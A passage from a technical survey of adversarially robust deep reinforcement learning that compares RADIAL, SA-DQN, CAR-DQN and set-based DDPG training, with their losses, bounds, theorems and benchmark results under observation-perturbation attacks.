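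Oikarinen and colleagues use a dueling DQN, which removes some of this looseness. It computes each Q-value as a state value shared by all actions plus an advantage for the particular action. They bound only the advantages and leave the state value at its clean prediction. An attacker can change the state value too, but this shifts every Q-value equally without changing which action has the highest. The resulting $l_a$ and $u_a$ are therefore good for comparing actions, but they are not strict bounds on the Q-values.

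The loss also covers only actions with lower predicted values than the one taken. DQN agents sometimes explore by taking random actions, and if the agent took B in the example, $Q_{\text{diff}}$ would be zero and that transition would contribute nothing. A reviewer suggested a symmetric version that also covers actions with higher predicted values. In the Atari game BankHeist, it raised the score under the largest attack tested from 1,183 to 1,305 but slightly lowered the natural return. In RoadRunner, it lowered the natural return from 44,495 to 34,905.

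### How this differs from SA-DQN

SA-DQN's penalty looks similar. For each state in a batch, Zhang and colleagues add

$$\max\left\{\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\ \max_{y\ne a^*}\left[Q(\tilde s,y)-Q(\tilde s,a^*)\right],\ -c\right\},$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest clean Q-value. The term stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ for every allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues describe $c$ only as a small positive constant, and according to Oikarinen and colleagues SA-DQN sets it to 1.

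A fixed margin of 1 pushes the network towards wrong predictions if the true values are less than 1 apart. Suppose that A's true value is 2 and B's is 1.5. Even with no attacker, correct predictions leave a gap of only 0.5, so the penalty reaches its minimum only if the network overestimates A, underestimates B, or both. RADIAL's margin is a fraction of the gap, so correct predictions incur no penalty once the intervals are narrow enough. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN did overestimate its Q-values in an episode of the Atari game Freeway.

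The two penalties also differ in how they treat switches between actions of nearly equal value. SA-DQN tries to prevent even these switches, whereas RADIAL-DQN permits them through the weight $Q_{\text{diff}}$. In Pong, for example, bounds prove that no attack with a budget of 1/255 can change any of the SA-DQN agent's actions, but they prove this for only 89% of the RADIAL-DQN agent's actions. Both agents still win every point at that budget. With perturbations five times as large, RADIAL-DQN keeps its perfect score of 21, while SA-DQN drops to about $-20$.

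### Overlap between action scores in A3C

A3C has no Q-values for individual actions, so RADIAL-A3C takes the weight from the action probabilities and the overlap from the scores $z$ that enter the softmax:

$$\pi_{\text{diff}}(s,y)=\max(0,\,\pi(a|s)-\pi(y|s)),\qquad \mathrm{Ovl}(s,y)=\max\left(0,\;\overline z_y-\underline z_a+\tfrac12\max(0,z_a-z_y)\right),$$

where $\overline z_y$ and $\underline z_a$ are the upper and lower bounds on the scores. If the outputs in the example were scores, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38. The weight would be about 0.24, the overlap term would again be 0.35, and the penalty would be about 0.086.

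The weight here is a gap between action probabilities, which shows only how strongly the policy currently favors one action over another, whereas a gap between Q-values predicts lost reward. Early in training, when the probabilities are nearly equal, the penalty is close to zero even in states where one action is disastrous. It grows as the policy assigns more of the probability to one action.

### Bounding the loss itself

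The upper-bound loss starts from the ordinary loss and works out how bad it could become. For DQN, let $T=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ be the usual target. The adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left\{(T-l_a)^2,(T-u_a)^2\right\}+\sum_{y\ne a}\max\left\{(Q(s,y)-l_y)^2,(Q(s,y)-u_y)^2\right\}\right].$$

The squared distance from $T$ to a point in an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the first term covers every output the attacker could cause for $a$. The sum adds a penalty for wide intervals on the actions not taken. In the example, suppose the target for A is 1.9, so the ordinary loss is $(1.9-2)^2=0.01$. The end of A's interval farther from the target is 2.4, which gives 0.25, and B's interval adds 0.04, so the adversarial loss is 0.29.

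With a budget of zero, this loss equals the ordinary loss, whereas the overlap loss equals zero. With a positive budget, it penalises both upward and downward errors. In the example, the term for A comes from the optimistic end of the interval, so this version of RADIAL is pessimistic about the loss rather than the Q-value. For a dueling network with the state value held at its clean prediction, the loss is not quite the strict upper bound that the paper describes, because an attacker can also change the state value.

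For A3C, the part of the ordinary loss that trains the actor is $-A_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$. RADIAL-A3C replaces the probability with its lower bound $\underline\pi$ if the advantage is positive or zero and with its upper bound $\overline\pi$ if it is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[A_t^2-\beta\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\begin{cases}A_t\log\underline\pi(a_t|s_t)&\text{if }A_t\ge0\\A_t\log\overline\pi(a_t|s_t)&\text{if }A_t<0\end{cases}\right].$$

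The squared advantage, which trains the critic, and the exploration bonus $\beta\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ are the same as in the clean loss. In the example, IBP bounds the probability of A between 0.48 and 0.75. If the agent took A and the advantage was $+2$, the policy term rises from 0.95 to 1.49. If the advantage was $-2$, it rises from $-0.95$ to $-0.57$.

PPO works with the ratio between the new and the old probability, and RADIAL-PPO substitutes the same bounds there. With $\hat\pi$ equal to $\underline\pi$ for good actions and $\overline\pi$ for bad ones, the loss is

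$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\min\left(\hat\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\hat\rho_t,1-\eta,1+\eta)A_t\right)\right],\qquad \hat\rho_t=\frac{\hat\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The old probability in the denominator needs no bound, because the old policy collected its data from clean observations.

Suppose the old and new policies both give the action a probability of 0.6, its bounds under attack are 0.5 and 0.7, and the clip range is $\eta=0.2$. If the advantage is $+2$, the ordinary loss is $-2$. The worst-case ratio is $0.5/0.6=0.83$, which is inside the clip range, so the adversarial loss is $-1.67$. If the advantage is $-2$, the ordinary loss is 2, the worst-case ratio is $0.7/0.6=1.17$, and the adversarial loss is 2.33. In both cases the adversarial loss is 0.33 higher than the ordinary loss, and training can reduce the adversarial loss by narrowing the bounds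 as well as by changing the probability.

PPO's clip also limits policy changes less tightly when the bounds are wide. In ordinary PPO, making a good action more likely stops improving the objective once the action's probability reaches 1.2 times the old one, here 0.72. The adversarial loss applies this limit to the lower bound, so increases still improve the objective until the bound reaches 0.72. If the bound is then 0.1 below the clean probability, the clean probability is 0.82, or 1.37 times the old one.

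For robots with many joints, actions with negative advantages can also dominate the adversarial loss. In the Gaussian example with six joints, the lower bound on the density is about 2% of the clean density, and the upper bound is about 9.5 times it. If the old and new policies agree on the clean observation, an advantage of $+2$ contributes $-0.05$ to the adversarial loss, while an advantage of $-2$ contributes 19. This imbalance is another reason to begin training with a budget near zero.

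Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that RADIAL's released code uses a different PPO loss from the one in the paper. The code takes the minimum over six terms, a clipped and an unclipped one for each of the lower, clean and upper ratios. The two losses seem to differ only in form, since they give the same number as long as the clean probability lies between its bounds. If the advantage is positive, both kinds of term grow with the ratio, so the minimum comes from the lower ratio, and if the advantage is negative, it comes from the upper one.

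### Why PPO does not use the overlap loss

The overlap loss compares the chosen action with each of the others and sums the results. A robot's action is a set of real numbers, so the sum would have to become an integral over the whole action space. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that leaving out the chosen action would not change this integral, because that action is a single point. The loss would therefore penalise the action for overlapping with itself and with neighbours so close that the difference doesn't matter.

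An overlap loss also needs a separate interval for each action to compare. A Q-network provides these, but a Gaussian policy outputs only a mean and a spread. One could instead compare bounds on densities, estimating the integral over actions from random samples. Oikarinen and colleagues considered this but thought a loss designed for continuous control was better. Their upper-bound loss needs only the density of the action the agent took. They also use it for PPO on games with discrete actions, where an overlap loss would have been possible.

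### Attacks that continue after the current step

Each of these losses bounds the effect of an attack on the current observation. The DQN target $T$ comes from a clean next state, and the advantages in A3C and PPO come from clean episodes and a clean critic, so none of the losses uses the lower bound at one state to compute the value of the previous state.

Suppose that, on clean observations, the safe path home is worth 10 and the path past the bomb is worth 9.9. $Q_{\text{diff}}$ between them is then only 0.1, so the overlap loss hardly penalises a switch to the dangerous path. RADIAL may still help, because states near the bomb can appear in training batches and the network can learn to act stably there. But if a perturbation within the budget can make two situations on that path look the same, and they need different actions, no network can be safe in both. The agent should then avoid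 the path, but RADIAL's loss does not train it to do so.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning makes the omission exact. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of the policy and $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ its return under attacker $\nu$. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi\circ\nu},\ a\sim\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

where $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is the clean advantage and $d^{\pi\circ\nu}$ describes how often the agent visits each state under attack. Clean advantages are therefore enough to compute the damage, provided that one averages them over the states that the attacked agent visits. RADIAL averages over states from clean episodes instead, because those are the ones it has.

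The cost of this substitution appears in a theorem by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, without clipping, RADIAL's PPO loss is the negative of the average clean advantage under a worst-case policy, and they prove for the strongest attacker $\nu$ that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\ a\sim\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D_{TV}\right],$$

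where $D_{TV}$ is the distance between the clean and the attacked action probabilities. The advantage term is RADIAL's loss up to a constant factor. The distance term covers the drift into states that clean episodes seldom reach, and it is the quantity that SA-PPO penalises.

The distance term is much larger than the advantage term. Advantages average to zero under the clean policy, so shifting the action probabilities by a distance $D_{TV}$ can lower their average by at most $2D_{TV}\max|A^\pi|$. The distance term is therefore at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as the advantage term, or 99 times at $\gamma=0.99$. This compares two parts of a worst-case bound, and the real damage from drift may be far smaller. Still, nothing in the bound suggests that RADIAL's loss alone controls the return under attack, which is a reason to combine it with SA-PPO's penalty. Andam and colleagues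 found that doing so raised RADIAL's lowest return under learned attackers on all three robots they tested.

Their theorem assumes that the worst-case policy is a real policy, which RADIAL's $\hat\pi$ generally isn't. RADIAL picks the most damaging bound separately for each action in the batch. A real attacker has to choose one perturbation before the policy draws its action, so it cannot minimise the probability of every good action and maximise that of every bad one at once. With three or more actions, the values of $\hat\pi$ may not add up to 1. RADIAL can therefore overestimate the damage an attacker could do at a single step, but it leaves out all the damage from later steps.

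The bounds also cover only changes to what the agent sees. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation (2025)* tests RADIAL against an attacker who alters the environment itself. RADIAL's agents resisted these attacks to some extent, but they did markedly worse than other agents when nothing was altered, and a defence designed for such changes gave much better protection.

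### Results on Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL on the same four Atari games as Zhang and colleagues. To make the comparison with SA-DQN fair, they started from the ordinary DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released and continued training with the overlap loss, raising the budget to 1/255. They attacked the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD), which took ten small steps on every frame towards an image that changes the agent's action, staying within the budget. The table gives mean scores over 20 runs, including tests with three and five times the training budget.

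| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
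| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, RADIAL-DQN is only slightly better than SA-DQN. The differences become large at higher budgets, most clearly in RoadRunner, where RADIAL-DQN scores 39,560 at 3/255 and SA-DQN scores 20,170. Robust training reduces RADIAL-DQN's natural return on these games by almost nothing. RADIAL-A3C has no result for Freeway because A3C did not learn that game.

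With DQN, the upper-bound loss did much worse than the overlap loss. In RoadRunner the agent scored 40,815 without an attack but only 4,240 at 1/255. In Pong the score without an attack fell to 9.9. In Freeway the agent scored 21.75 at every attack budget, and the bounds proved that no perturbation of up to 1/255 could change any of its actions, as one would expect from an agent whose actions barely depend on the screen. One likely reason is that the upper-bound loss penalises the width of every interval, even when the actions are already far apart, while the overlap penalty stops once the intervals are separate enough. With A3C the upper-bound loss was also worse, but by less. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum (2022)*, which builds on RADIAL-DQN, uses the overlap loss for the same reason.

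So the loss with the stronger mathematical guarantee produced worse agents. An upper bound on the TD loss limits prediction errors, but a DQN agent's performance under attack depends on whether the attack changes its ranking of actions.

The PGD scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the attack tries to change the agent's action, not to lower its reward, and a changed action is sometimes an improvement. RADIAL-A3C scores more in RoadRunner at 5/255 than at 3/255, and Oikarinen and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that the attack is weak. Ordinary A3C agents with no robust training also did well against small perturbations. One kept its perfect score in Pong at 3/255, and another lost only a tenth of its RoadRunner score at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the pooling layers in the A3C network reduce the effect of small changes to the image, and that random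 actions during training prepare the agent for occasional mistakes. RADIAL-A3C's results are therefore partly due to the network and the algorithm as well as to the bounds.

### Results on unseen levels and simulated robots

The ProcGen games generate new levels automatically, so researchers can test agents on unseen levels. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO and RADIAL-PPO on 200 levels each of three games, with a much larger network than they used for Atari and a budget of 1/255. They then tested the agents over 1,000 episodes on levels drawn from the full range.

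On unseen levels of Fruitbot, PPO and RADIAL-PPO both scored 26.1 without an attack. Under an attack of size 5/255, PPO's score fell to 8.5 and RADIAL-PPO's to 25.8. In Coinrun both started at about 6.7, and the attack halved PPO's score but left RADIAL-PPO's unchanged. In Jumper, PPO scored slightly higher without an attack (4.2 against 3.9) and slightly lower under the attack (3.2 against 3.6). RADIAL-PPO's robustness came with a larger loss in score on the training levels, where it scored 6.6 in Jumper and PPO scored 8.7.

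In these tests the agents always took their most probable action. When they instead sampled actions from their policies, as in training, PPO had the higher natural score on unseen levels of all three games, and in Jumper it stayed slightly ahead at 1/255. At 5/255 RADIAL-PPO was still far better in Fruitbot and clearly better in the other two. Its robustness therefore carries over to new levels with both ways of choosing actions. Its natural score on new levels, however, was lower than PPO's in every game when actions were sampled, and in Jumper even when they were not.

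The continuous-control experiments compared RADIAL-PPO with PPO and SA-PPO on three MuJoCo robots. They used Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which searches for the observation that moves the mean action furthest from its value on the unperturbed observation. RADIAL-PPO was trained with a budget of 0.075 on Walker2d and Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah. The scores are means over 50 episodes.

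| Robot | Agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,635 | 1,969 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 2,034 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,365 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,685 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
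| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO is well ahead on Walker2d. On Hopper, its lead over SA-PPO at a budget of 0.075 is smaller than the margin of error. On HalfCheetah, plain PPO is the best agent up to 0.075, so both robust methods give up reward there for protection that the agent doesn't need against this attack. Plain PPO collapses only at 0.15, where SA-PPO scores slightly more than RADIAL-PPO.

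The margins of error describe how much scores vary between test episodes, but results also vary a good deal between training runs. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method and environment for their own PPO comparison. A natural return on Walker2d that is 1,600 points above PPO's may be partly due to a lucky run.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried one attack that looks ahead. They trained a model of each robot's dynamics, simulated three steps, and searched for the observation that would move the robot furthest from its normal course. At a perturbation size of 0.075, the scores were close to those under MAD, with 4,350 on Walker2d, 3,439 on Hopper and 4,383 on HalfCheetah. They call the experiment preliminary, and pushing a robot off its usual course does not necessarily make it fail.

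All these results come from the version that Oikarinen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, and the attacks of that time can miss much larger drops in return. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an SA-PPO agent for Hopper kept a return of 3,443 under MAD, which looks for the largest change of action, but only 1,236 under Robust Sarsa, which learns a Q-function for the agent and uses it to look for the most harmful change. When Andam and colleagues retrained RADIAL-PPO on Hopper and ran learned attackers against it at the same budget of 0.075, its return fell from 3,487 to 859.

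## Keeping the critic accurate over every perturbed input

RADIAL-DQN did well with a loss that compared actions but badly with one that was an upper bound on the TD error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, nevertheless train on the TD error alone. They argue that a Q-network is robust if its errors are small everywhere, and that an ordinary DQN agent is fragile because training makes its errors small only on average. Their method, CAR-DQN ("consistent adversarial robust" DQN), trains on the largest error over all the observations an attacker could supply.

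### How a small average error leaves every state open to attack

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and action A is worth 0.5 more than action B in every state. A network predicts both values correctly except on 50 narrow spikes, spaced 0.02 apart, where it overestimates B's value by 1. If each spike is a millionth wide, the average error for B is 0.00005, and an agent that visits all states equally often lands on a spike once in 20,000 steps. But every state lies within 0.01 of a spike, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can make the agent choose B at every step.

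A limit on the largest error rules this out. If no prediction is off by more than $\delta$, the network can rank two actions wrongly only where their true values differ by at most $2\delta$. In the example, any $\delta$ below 0.25 guarantees that the agent chooses A whatever it observes.

Li and colleagues use norms to express the contrast. For finite $p$, the norm $\|Q-Q^*\|_p=\left(\int|Q-Q^*|^p\right)^{1/p}$ is a kind of average distance from the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, while $p=\infty$ gives the largest distance. They construct a decision process in which, for every finite $p$, a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small norm $\|Q-Q^*\|_p$ and choose the right action in almost every state, yet be vulnerable to attack in almost every state. In the same process, if the largest error is small, the vulnerable states all lie in a strip about $2\epsilon$ wide around the point where the best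 action changes. The theorem shows that a small average error does not guarantee robustness, but not that training produces such spikes in error, though the near-zero scores of ordinary DQN agents under tiny perturbations suggest something like them.

Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so the practical measure is the Bellman error $\mathcal{T}Q-Q$, where

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

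Applying $\mathcal{T}$ to two Q-functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. It follows that

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\mathcal{T}Q-Q\|_\infty.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 100, so keeping every Q-value within 0.25 of the truth calls for a Bellman error of at most 0.0025 in every state. Li and colleagues prove that no norm with a finite $p$ gives comparable control over the largest error in every environment, which is why they use the "Bellman infinity-error".

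### When the best ordinary policy is also the most robust

Even a perfect Q-function gives no protection if an attacker can make two states that need different actions look alike. Li and colleagues therefore assume that

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\tilde s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ and every }\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s).$$

Under this consistency assumption, an agent that knows $Q^*$ chooses an optimal action at every step from any observation the attacker can supply. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack, and robustness need not reduce natural return. The three-state environment by Zhang and colleagues violates the assumption because swapping the observations makes every action wrong.

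The assumption also shows up in the Bellman equation for an attacked agent, whose value for the next state is

$$\min_{\tilde s'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s')}Q\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\tilde s',a')\big).$$

The agent chooses its action based on $\tilde s'$, but the true state is $s'$. $Q^*$ solves this equation if the assumption holds. Unlike $\mathcal{T}$, the attacked version does not always bring two Q-functions closer together, so repeated updates need not converge. Li and colleagues prove only that the updates end up within a distance proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$ when rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state.

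Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If any two states are connected by a chain of states, each within $\epsilon$ of the next, the same action must be best in all of them. The assumption is more plausible for Atari frames at a budget of 1/255, because moving a ball or a car by one pixel usually changes some pixel values by far more than 1/255.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, drop the assumption and instead restrict the attacker to observations with the same best action as the true state. This leads to the same conclusion but excludes some of the most harmful attacks by definition. They argue that the exclusion hardly matters because it affects only states within $\epsilon$ of a tie between best actions or of a jump in $Q^*$. They estimate the volume of these states at about $\epsilon^d$,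 where $d$ is the number of state dimensions.

That estimate holds for isolated points. But if $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action changes from one region to another, the ties fill the whole border between the regions, and the strip around it has a volume proportional to $\epsilon$. Volume is also a poor measure of how often the agent visits the strip. When a controller balances a pole, the best push changes direction near the upright position, where a good controller keeps the pole most of the time. A wrong action near a tie loses little value at any one step, but the attacker can cause one at every step.

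As evidence, Li and colleagues plot returns with and without a PGD attack over five training runs on each of four Atari games. The curves are nearly the same, as expected for a budget of 1/255 if the assumption holds. This evidence is weak, though, because PGD does not plan ahead, and RADIAL-DQN's scores at that budget also match its scores without an attack.

### From the maximum to a loss

The quantity that Li and colleagues set out to minimise is

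$$\sup_{s,a}\ d(s,a)\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\left|(\mathcal{T}Q)(\tilde s,a)-Q(\tilde s,a)\right|,$$

where $d(s,a)$ measures how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. This weight already softens the maximum, since the network may be badly wrong in a state that the agent rarely visits. Random exploration gives every state and action some chance of a visit, which is all that the theorem requires, but its guarantee gets weaker in proportion to the rarest one.

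The expression $(\mathcal{T}Q)(\tilde s,a)$ depends on the reward and next state that would follow if $\tilde s$ were the true state. The agent was in $s$, so CAR-DQN uses the target from $s$ instead. Li and colleagues prove that, in a smooth environment, the original loss exceeds the resulting substitute loss by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. They also warn that pushing the substitute loss too low may raise the original loss.

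Nor can anyone search all states for the largest error. CAR-DQN computes a weighted sum over a batch of stored transitions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\alpha_i e_i,\qquad e_i=\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s_i)}\left|T_i-Q(\tilde s,a_i)\right|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\lambda}}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the usual DQN target, computed from the clean next state. A small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst transition, and a very large $\lambda$ gives a plain average. If a batch contains two transitions with errors of 0.5 and 1.5, then at $\lambda=1$ their weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the loss is 1.23, between the average of 1 and the maximum of 1.5. (The implementation replaces the absolute value with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.)

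CAR-DQN has two versions, which differ in how they estimate $e_i$. One searches for a damaging observation with PGD, and its estimate is too low whenever the search misses the worst case. The other uses the distance from the target to the farther end of the IBP interval, so its estimate is too high whenever the interval is loose. In the two-action network, with a target of 1.9 for A, IBP's interval of $[1.6,2.4]$ gives an error of 0.5, but the true worst-case error is 0.1 because the output is 2 for every allowed observation.

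With IBP, each $e_i$ is a sound upper bound on the distance between the target and any output the attacker could cause in that state. The full loss still only estimates the infinity-error, because a batch of 32 transitions can miss the worst state. The target is also a prediction, and like RADIAL's targets, it leaves out later attacks. If the consistency assumption holds, this omission doesn't harm an accurate agent. Otherwise, CAR-DQN also gives the agent no reason to avoid the path past the bomb.

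### Results on the Atari games

Li and colleagues started from the same ordinary DQN agents as Oikarinen and colleagues and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, raising the perturbation budget to 1/255. They compared CAR-DQN with the released RADIAL-DQN agents and with their own reimplementation of WocaR-DQN, Liang and colleagues' method that adds a worst-case critic. They tested the agents against PGD and MinBest, both of which try to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The table gives the 2025 paper's mean scores over 50 episodes. The last column gives the share of frames in which bounds prove that no perturbation of up to 1/255 can change the action.

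| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 | MinBest 5/255 | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 89.8% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 97.9% |
| | CAR-DQN (IBP) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
| | CAR-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | −21.0 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 31.2 | 99.8% |
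| | WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 99.2% |
| | CAR-DQN (IBP) | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 98.1% |
| | CAR-DQN (PGD) | 34.0 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 3.8 | 26.2 | 0% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,346 | 1,093 | 733 | 98.2% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,323 | 1,094 | 1,041 | 98.7% |
| | CAR-DQN (IBP) | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 1,234 | 97.4% |
| | CAR-DQN (PGD) | 1,307 | 1,243 | 908 | 83 | 819 | 0% |
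| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 25,434 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 15,050 | 95.6% |
| | CAR-DQN (IBP) | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 21,102 | 76.0% |
| | CAR-DQN (PGD) | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 23,218 | 0% |

At the perturbation budget used in training, the IBP version of CAR-DQN roughly matches RADIAL-DQN on three games. In RoadRunner, where standard errors are around 1,000 points, it leads by about 3,500 under PGD but only 1,400 under MinBest. At larger budgets, RADIAL-DQN is far ahead in RoadRunner, while CAR-DQN holds up better in BankHeist and, under MinBest, in Pong. RADIAL-DQN's Pong agent wins every point under PGD at 5/255 but averages only 4.9 under MinBest, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on a single attack.

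CAR-DQN's share of certified actions in RoadRunner is low, perhaps because its loss does not directly separate the intervals of different actions. The share also varies between agents. Li and colleagues trained another CAR-DQN agent on the same game for their 2024 comparison of norms, and it reached 94.7%.

The PGD version does well at 1/255, where it scores more than twice as much in RoadRunner as SA-DQN trained with PGD. But the bounds certify none of its actions, and its score collapses in all four games under PGD at 5/255. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to PGD's errors being too low and IBP's too high.

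The CAR-DQN experiments with different norms suggest that most of the robustness comes from taking the maximum over perturbations, and less from the weighting over states. In RoadRunner, an agent trained on the ordinary average TD error scores 0 under a PGD attack at 1/255. Using the worst perturbation of each observation and then averaging over the batch, which is CAR-DQN with $\lambda=\infty$, raises the score to 36,760. With $\lambda=1$, the score is 48,230. Training only on the worst transition in each batch is closest to the theory but scores 24,540, because it leaves the rest of the batch unused. In the other three games, the choice of $\lambda$ makes little difference.

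RADIAL's upper-bound loss has almost the same main term as the $\lambda=\infty$ loss, but it scored only 4,240 in RoadRunner. This fits the suspicion that RADIAL's extra penalty on the intervals of actions not taken lowered its score, though the two methods also differ in other training details. CAR-DQN took 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 20 for WocaR-DQN on the same hardware.

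### The same idea for PPO

The 2025 paper extends the argument to policies. Li and colleagues describe PPO as moving the policy towards an improved one that favours actions with high advantages. Training reduces the average distance between the two policies across states. They prove that every state can remain open to attack even when this average is small, but that keeping the maximum distance small confines the danger mostly to states near those where the best action changes.

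For each action in a batch, CAR-PPO computes PPO's clipped loss under the most damaging perturbation, the same worst case that RADIAL-PPO bounds, and subtracts a bonus for random policies. It weights these losses as CAR-DQN weights its errors, but a PPO loss can be negative, which changes the effect of the weights. In the earlier PPO example, the worst-case loss was $-1.67$ for an advantage of $+2$ and 2.33 for an advantage of $-2$. At $\lambda=1$, and ignoring the bonus, the second action receives 98% of the weight. It would receive the same share with no attacker, so the weights mainly emphasize actions that turned out badly, wherever they occurred. Li and colleagues report superior performance for CAR-PPO on simulated robots too, using the median of 17 agents per method to allow for luck in training.

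### Carrying a set of observations through actor and critic

CAR-DQN's loss uses only the end of each interval that is farther from the target. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole set of outputs and train the network to make that set smaller. Their method extends deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm for continuous control. In DDPG, the actor outputs a single action $\mu(s)$, and the critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts its value. The critic learns from TD errors, as in DQN. Training adjusts the actor along the slope of the critic's prediction, so if the critic predicts more reward for a slightly stronger push, the actor learns to push slightly harder.

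The sets are zonotopes, which are shapes built from a centre $c$ and a matrix of generators $G$:

$$\langle c,G\rangle=\{c+G\beta:\ \beta\in[-1,1]^q\}.$$

Each column of $G$ is a direction in which the set extends, and its coefficient in $\beta$ ranges from $-1$ to 1. The observations within the budget form the zonotope $\langle s,\epsilon I\rangle$, with one generator per coordinate. A linear layer maps $\langle c,G\rangle$ exactly to $\langle Wc+b,WG\rangle$. For an unstable ReLU neuron, two parallel lines with slope $u/(u-l)$ enclose the curve, and a new generator covers the gap between them. DeepZ uses this relaxation.

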